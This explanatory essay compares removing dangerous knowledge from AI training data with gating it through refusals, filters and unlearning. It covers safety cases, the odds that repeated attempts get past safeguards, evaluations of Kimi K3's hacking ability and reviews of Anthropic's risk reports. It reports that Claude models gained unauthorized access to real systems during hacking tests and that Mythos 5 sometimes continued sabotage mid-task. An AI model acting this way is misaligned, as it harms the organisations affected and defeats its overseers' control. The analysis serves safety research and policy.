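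Model size may explain the conflict. A model with 100 million parameters probably can't work out multiplication, whereas a leading model can reason through an unfamiliar problem at length. The measurements also differ. Roland and colleagues measured how well models predict text about a subject, which depends heavily on knowing the subject's vocabulary and facts, while the cyber tests measure whether an attack works. A model could be poor at predicting the next word of a security paper and still find the flaw in a program it is given.

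The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the hypothesis. How well filtering works depends on how much of an ability the model can rebuild from the material that remains, and more capable models can rebuild more. Filtering works best when an ability depends on facts that are hard to infer and hard to look up, because one missing fact can then block a task even if the model has every other skill it needs. Much of hacking doesn't depend on facts like these, because the model can usually find what it needs in the code under attack.

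Nobody has yet tested this directly. A direct test would train models of several sizes on data without any security material, then measure how many security facts they know and how often they succeed at finding and exploiting flaws. If the hypothesis is right, models of every size would lack the facts, but the larger ones would succeed more often.

### What legitimate users lose

A filter misses some hazardous documents and flags some harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* has a precision of only 44% at the setting where it catches 98% of hazardous documents, so more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. The model loses whatever it would have learned from these harmless documents.

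Standard tests may miss this loss. *Deep Ignorance* checked general knowledge with most of MMLU and tested high-school and college biology separately. It left out virology and medical genetics, the subjects where a vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice the loss, because they overlap too much with WMDP. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing only the biology articles also made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

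In cybersecurity, the division between useful and dangerous abilities is more favorable, at least for now. Defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, and Opus 5 finds them nearly as well as Mythos 5. Defenders lose more with Opus 5 when they have to prove that a flaw is dangerous, which often means writing the exploit.

With removable modules, a company might not have to choose between the two groups. Four modules can be turned on or off in 16 combinations after one training run, so a hospital laboratory could have a model with virology but not cybersecurity, and a software company could have one with cybersecurity but not virology. Roland and colleagues found that turning on all the modules at once did not reduce the model's performance on the subjects those modules covered. They warn, however, that if a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to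 separate the two cleanly.

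## Which safety claims does a gate support, and which need removal?

A developer who kept dangerous material out of training can argue that the model doesn't know how to cause the harm. If the developer relies on refusals and filters instead, the model may still know how, so the developer has to argue that nobody will get it to help. Either argument can justify a release, but they need different evidence and fail under different conditions.

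### Inability and safeguards

In six British industries, companies present evidence about hazardous systems as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to AI. They compare a dangerous model to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant, because the robber is in jail, or because the robber does not steal. They call these arguments inability, control and trustworthiness. (A fourth, deference, relies on the word of a credible AI adviser.)

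An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if its developer published the weights and lifted every restriction. A safeguards argument is that the model could cause the harm, but something would stop it. It combines control arguments, which rely on measures around the model, such as filters and monitoring, with trustworthiness arguments, which rely on the model's own conduct, including its refusals.

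Clymer and colleagues say that safety arguments based on control or trustworthiness require secure weights. Anyone with a copy of the model could run it without the control measures or train it to behave differently. A developer who publishes the weights can therefore rely only on arguments from inability.

They also list unlearning under control, and add that the developer should keep checking that the model hasn't reacquired the knowledge. Most current unlearning belongs under control, because a little retraining usually brings the knowledge back. Unlearning would support an inability argument only if the model still failed after fine-tuning.

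Either argument can support a safety claim if the other fails. Clymer and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind one of Anthropic's 2023 rules as the claim that models are probably safe if they cannot copy themselves and survive on the internet, or if their weights are secure and the developer monitors them well enough. The first condition may fail as models improve, so the developer needs to have met the second by then.

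### What each argument has to prove

To argue that a model is unable to cause a harm, a red team first lists the ways a user, or the model itself, could cause it if nothing restrained them. Testing these directly would be dangerous, so the team designs safer proxy tasks that a model would have to manage before it could carry out the real plans. One example from Clymer and colleagues is answering more than half of a set of questions about developing biological weapons. The model must fail such tasks even after fine-tuning on demonstrations of them.

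The developer then has to show that the test would find the ability if the model had it. Fine-tuning may miss an ability if the demonstrations are too few or show a different method from the one the model would use, if the training goes wrong, or if an advanced model resists it. For example, fine-tuning missed most of the hidden ability in Le and colleagues' rerouted model. The model also has to stay incapable while people use it, and attackers must not find much better methods than the red team did.

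Clymer and colleagues propose a margin of safety to address these gaps. Testers give the model easier versions of the dangerous task and measure how far short of the real one it falls. A model that only just fails the real task has no margin, but if it can barely manage the easiest version, a better prompt or a new set of tools is unlikely to make it dangerous.

A safeguards argument can hold even if the model passes every proxy task with the safeguards off. The developer has to show that people who try as hard as real attackers can't get past the safeguards, and that the safeguards are running wherever people use the model. Anthropic did not meet the second condition from May 2025 to April 2026, when, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that should stop its models from helping with biological weapons did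 not run on contractors' traffic. That doesn't mean any contractor asked for such help. But a red team that tested the public service in those months would have found the classifiers working, and its results would not have applied to the contractors.

Templates for company policies do not always separate the two arguments. The evaluation group METR wrote an example framework for companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice. It lists training data filtering, input and output monitoring, and safety fine-tuning together as safety mitigations. Of these, only data filtering could help support a claim of inability.

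### Who has access to what

The table shows which interventions a developer can still count on as people gain more control over the model.

| Who | Refusal training | Circuit breaker | Filters | Unlearning | Omitted training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Counts against casual misuse | Counts | Count | Counts | Counts for facts the user can't supply |
| Programmer using the developer's API | Counts for less | Counts for less | Count | Counts | Same as for a chat user |
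| Customer who can fine-tune | Hardly counts | Hardly counts | Count if they cover the customer's version | Hardly counts with most methods | Counts unless the customer has good documents |
| Holder of open or stolen weights | Does not count | Does not count | Do not count | Adds some cost | Counts up to the cost of teaching the subject |
| Model acting on its own | Depends on the model's disposition | Mostly untested | Count if they cover the model's actions | Counts for facts it can't look up or work out | Same as for unlearning |

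A programmer can automate thousands of attempts and, with some services, write the beginning of the model's answer. Refusal training is weakest against these methods. Unlearning with RMU resisted optimized prompts well, so it is useful as long as no one can change the model's weights or activations.

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. But the fine-tuned model still runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can filter both the customer's training data and the model's answers. A developer that offers fine-tuning should base its safety argument on those filters rather than on the original model's refusal rate.

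Of these interventions, omitting a subject from the training data is the only one that gives much protection against someone who has the weights. That protection ends once they find enough good documents to teach the model the subject.

The last row is different because the harm may occur without any user asking for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during hacking tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. One gate, the isolation of the test network, had failed because a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet. The developer had switched off the other gate, the models' usual cyber safeguards, to measure their hacking ability, as is standard in such tests.

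Refusal training has limited value in such cases because the model may not classify its actions as harmful. Behavior midway through a task also matters, since Mythos 5 sometimes continued sabotage that it would not start. Missing knowledge would limit a model whatever it was trying to do, but an agent with a web browser can look up much of that knowledge.

### Ten thousand attempts

A safeguard that fails rarely can still fail often enough for a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

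P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 10,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%. The attacker can expect about ten successes and has an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 693 attempts. To keep the chance of any success in 10,000 attempts below 1%, p would have to be about one in a million. By the 3/K approximation, showing that p is that low would take about three million tests with no successful attack.

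This is too gloomy if the developer notices the attempts. Suppose that each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability b = 0.05. The chance that an account succeeds before it loses access is

p / ( p + (1 − p)b ) = 0.001 / 0.05095 ≈ 2%

An attacker would need to go through 50 accounts for a 63% chance of one success. If new accounts are hard to get, bans can therefore greatly increase the effort needed for an attack that would otherwise be almost certain to succeed.

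It is difficult to judge how well detection works in practice. Anthropic (2026) reports that it disrupted misuse in seven areas, including cyberattacks and biological misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. This is encouraging, but the figures leave out misuse that nobody noticed. Even a large search can miss incidents. When Anthropic looked for its own hacking incidents, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

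The formula also overstates the danger if attempts are correlated. In an extreme case, one technique in a thousand always works and the others never do. Someone who picks a technique at random then has a 0.1% chance of success, whether they try it once or 10,000 times. But whoever finds the working technique can use it for every request and share it with others, so the same total risk is concentrated in one large failure. Attackers also learn from refusals and change their approach, which raises p as they go.

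The difficulty of a long attack depends on whether the attacker can save their progress. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who can keep every success needs about 10,000 attempts on average. If each failure meant starting again from the first step, the attack would be practically impossible. A red-team exercise that doesn't let people return to an earlier point after a block may therefore make a safeguard look much stronger than it is.

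A second safeguard can lower p, the chance that a harmful request gets through. Clymer and colleagues compare this to fitting independent brakes on each wheel of a car. If refusal training fails on one harmful request in 100 and a filter also misses one in 100, a harmful request gets past both once in 10,000 times, as long as the failures are unrelated. If the same requests defeat both safeguards, the rate stays at one in 100.

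Someone who runs a private copy faces no bans, so the more alarming calculation applies with few of these corrections. Repeated attempts help less when the model lacks the knowledge itself. If a procedure depends on one fact with four equally plausible answers, a model that doesn't know the fact will name the right answer within ten guesses about 94% of the time, but the user still can't tell which of the four is right without further work.

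### How developers and evaluators argue

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three arguments about misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. It first argues from inability, claiming that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argues from trustworthiness, claiming that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. Finally, it argues from control, claiming that Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. One limitation it lists is that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

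METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

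For its fairly light review, METR relied only on Anthropic's internal report and ran no tests of its own. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The review is best read as an informed judgment of Anthropic's argument.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities gets weaker with each generation of models. Clymer and colleagues predicted this in 2024, rating such "inability arguments" as strong but unlikely to last. They reasoned that a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those abilities too.

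METR's successive reviews suggest that the margin is shrinking. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage, partly because their capabilities were limited. In May, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, but found the report's own evidence of the models' inability inadequate.

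In November, reviewers with much more access to internal data agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold already (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that AI R&D capabilities are getting harder to measure. This particularly weakens inability arguments, because a developer who can't measure an ability can't show a safety margin.

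A single document may need a different argument for each risk. In its June system card, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as capable of helping people make known chemical and biological weapons, so for those weapons the case for release had to rest on safeguards. For novel weapons, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold. But it said this was much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Once Anthropic relied on safeguards, it needed to examine whether highly effective universal jailbreaks were available and how it could fix them, which its February risk report had already done.

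### The tests of Kimi K3

Any safety claim for Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 had to rely on limited ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) The testers turned off the closed US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or other offensive operations, so a safety claim could not rely on them even before anyone could download the model.

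The evidence on Kimi K3's ability was mixed. ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 did better on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

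UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real attacks would often be harder. But anyone with the weights can repeat a failed attempt. If the true success rate is one in ten, at least one of 30 independent attempts would succeed about 96% of the time.

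The ExploitBench result also would not justify saying that Kimi K3 "cannot" produce the most serious exploits. It succeeded on none of the 41 tasks, but its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 7%. The results were also preliminary, and the testers did not report fine-tuning the model, which is necessary to argue that it lacks the ability. The results support the claim that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models when tested, but a hospital or a small company can't use that comparison to determine whether its own network is safe.

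### What rules and company policies require

The EU's Code of Practice is the most detailed public guide to what regulators expect. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that its safety and security requirements apply only to models with systemic risk, in practice the most advanced ones.

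Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask developers to fully assess these risks before putting a model on the market. Developers should also run lighter tests at chosen points along the way, which they can define by who has access to the model or what tools it can use. If safeguards become much less effective, or seem likely to, the developer has to review its whole framework.

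The Code provides for giving evaluators the version with the fewest safety mitigations, which suits an inability argument. A safeguards argument also needs tests of the version people will use. Anthropic's June card reports results from one version or the other depending on context and labels which was used, so readers have to check the label before using a result in either argument.

According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Code requires developers to secure a model against unauthorized access until they publicly release its weights or take it out of service. Once the weights are public, anyone can obtain them, so a developer planning such a release should judge the risk as if filters and refusals were absent, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

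Anthropic adds protections around a model's weights and use when the model reaches a capability threshold. In effect, the company argues that a model below the threshold is safe because it lacks the relevant ability, and that a model above it is safe because of the safeguards. If tests underestimated a model's ability, the first argument would be wrong and the protections would also come late.

Critics doubt that such policies bind the company enough. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that the current version of the policy drops Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objects that the company's second policy document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both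 changes as necessary flexibility. The objection about internal use matters most when the model acts on its own, because a company may give its own agents access that no customer has.

### The case for removal

A developer who filters requests has to judge from each request whether the sender is a student or a professional attacker, and rarely knows. If the model lacks the dangerous facts, the developer doesn't have to make that judgment. A new jailbreak doesn't help an attacker in that case, because it can only bring out what the model already has.

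A misaligned model would also be easier to control if it lacked the relevant knowledge. Some information is so hard to work out from scratch that a model without it would be less dangerous even if nobody could follow its reasoning. A model could rediscover other information with enough thought, but today's models would have to do much of that thinking in writing, where a monitor could notice it.

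Fact removal is also comparatively easy to check. Deeb and Roger's retraining test trains the model to perform as well as it can, which makes it hard for underperformance to hide any facts that remain. Nobody has an equally direct test of whether a model's good behavior will last.

As models improve, they will be able to work out more of the missing knowledge, so removal may help most for a limited period and offer little protection against a system far more capable than people. A developer who wants the benefits of removal today mostly has to leave the material out of pretraining. Experiments on small models may not predict how much of it a large model can reconstruct.

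### The case for gates

Gates are better suited to abilities with both good and bad uses. For example, Anthropic offers the ability to write exploits to vetted users of Mythos but withholds it from users of Fable. Samwald and colleagues encourage this kind of precision, such as reducing biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

A developer who still runs the model can also correct a gate after release. Anthropic did this when Fable 5's filters proved too strict on biology and too weak against a new technique. If a pretraining filter removed too much, users have to wait for the next model or for further training on the missing material.

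But a gate that a developer can switch off for a good reason can also be off by mistake, as it was for Anthropic's contractors. Whether to gate an ability or remove it therefore depends on the ability and on who will hold the weights. Gates are probably worth their risks for skills that many legitimate users need, if only the developer runs the model. Leaving out facts that few legitimate users need makes the model only slightly less useful and protects against more people. A developer that releases open weights has no good safety argument unless it has removed the dangerous ability or shown that the model lacks it.

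### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Suppose that a company has used unlearning on hazardous biology, added filters, and kept the weights to itself. It announces: "We have removed the model's ability to help with biological weapons." The announcement doesn't mention who tried to get help, how hard they tried, or what happened when somebody retrained the model. With invented figures, a claim that the company could defend might read:

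Twenty experts spent 500 hours trying to get usable answers to 200 test questions about hazardous biology through the company's service, with its filters running. They got no usable answers, even though they could automate their requests and try again after a block. With the filters off, fine-tuning on 2,000 examples restored the model's score on held-out questions to its level before unlearning. A comparison model that had never seen the subject needed 50,000 examples to reach the same score. Anyone who obtained the weights could therefore recover the knowledge with about a twenty-fifth of the examples needed to teach it from scratch, so the company claims protection only for its own service and only while the weights remain secure.
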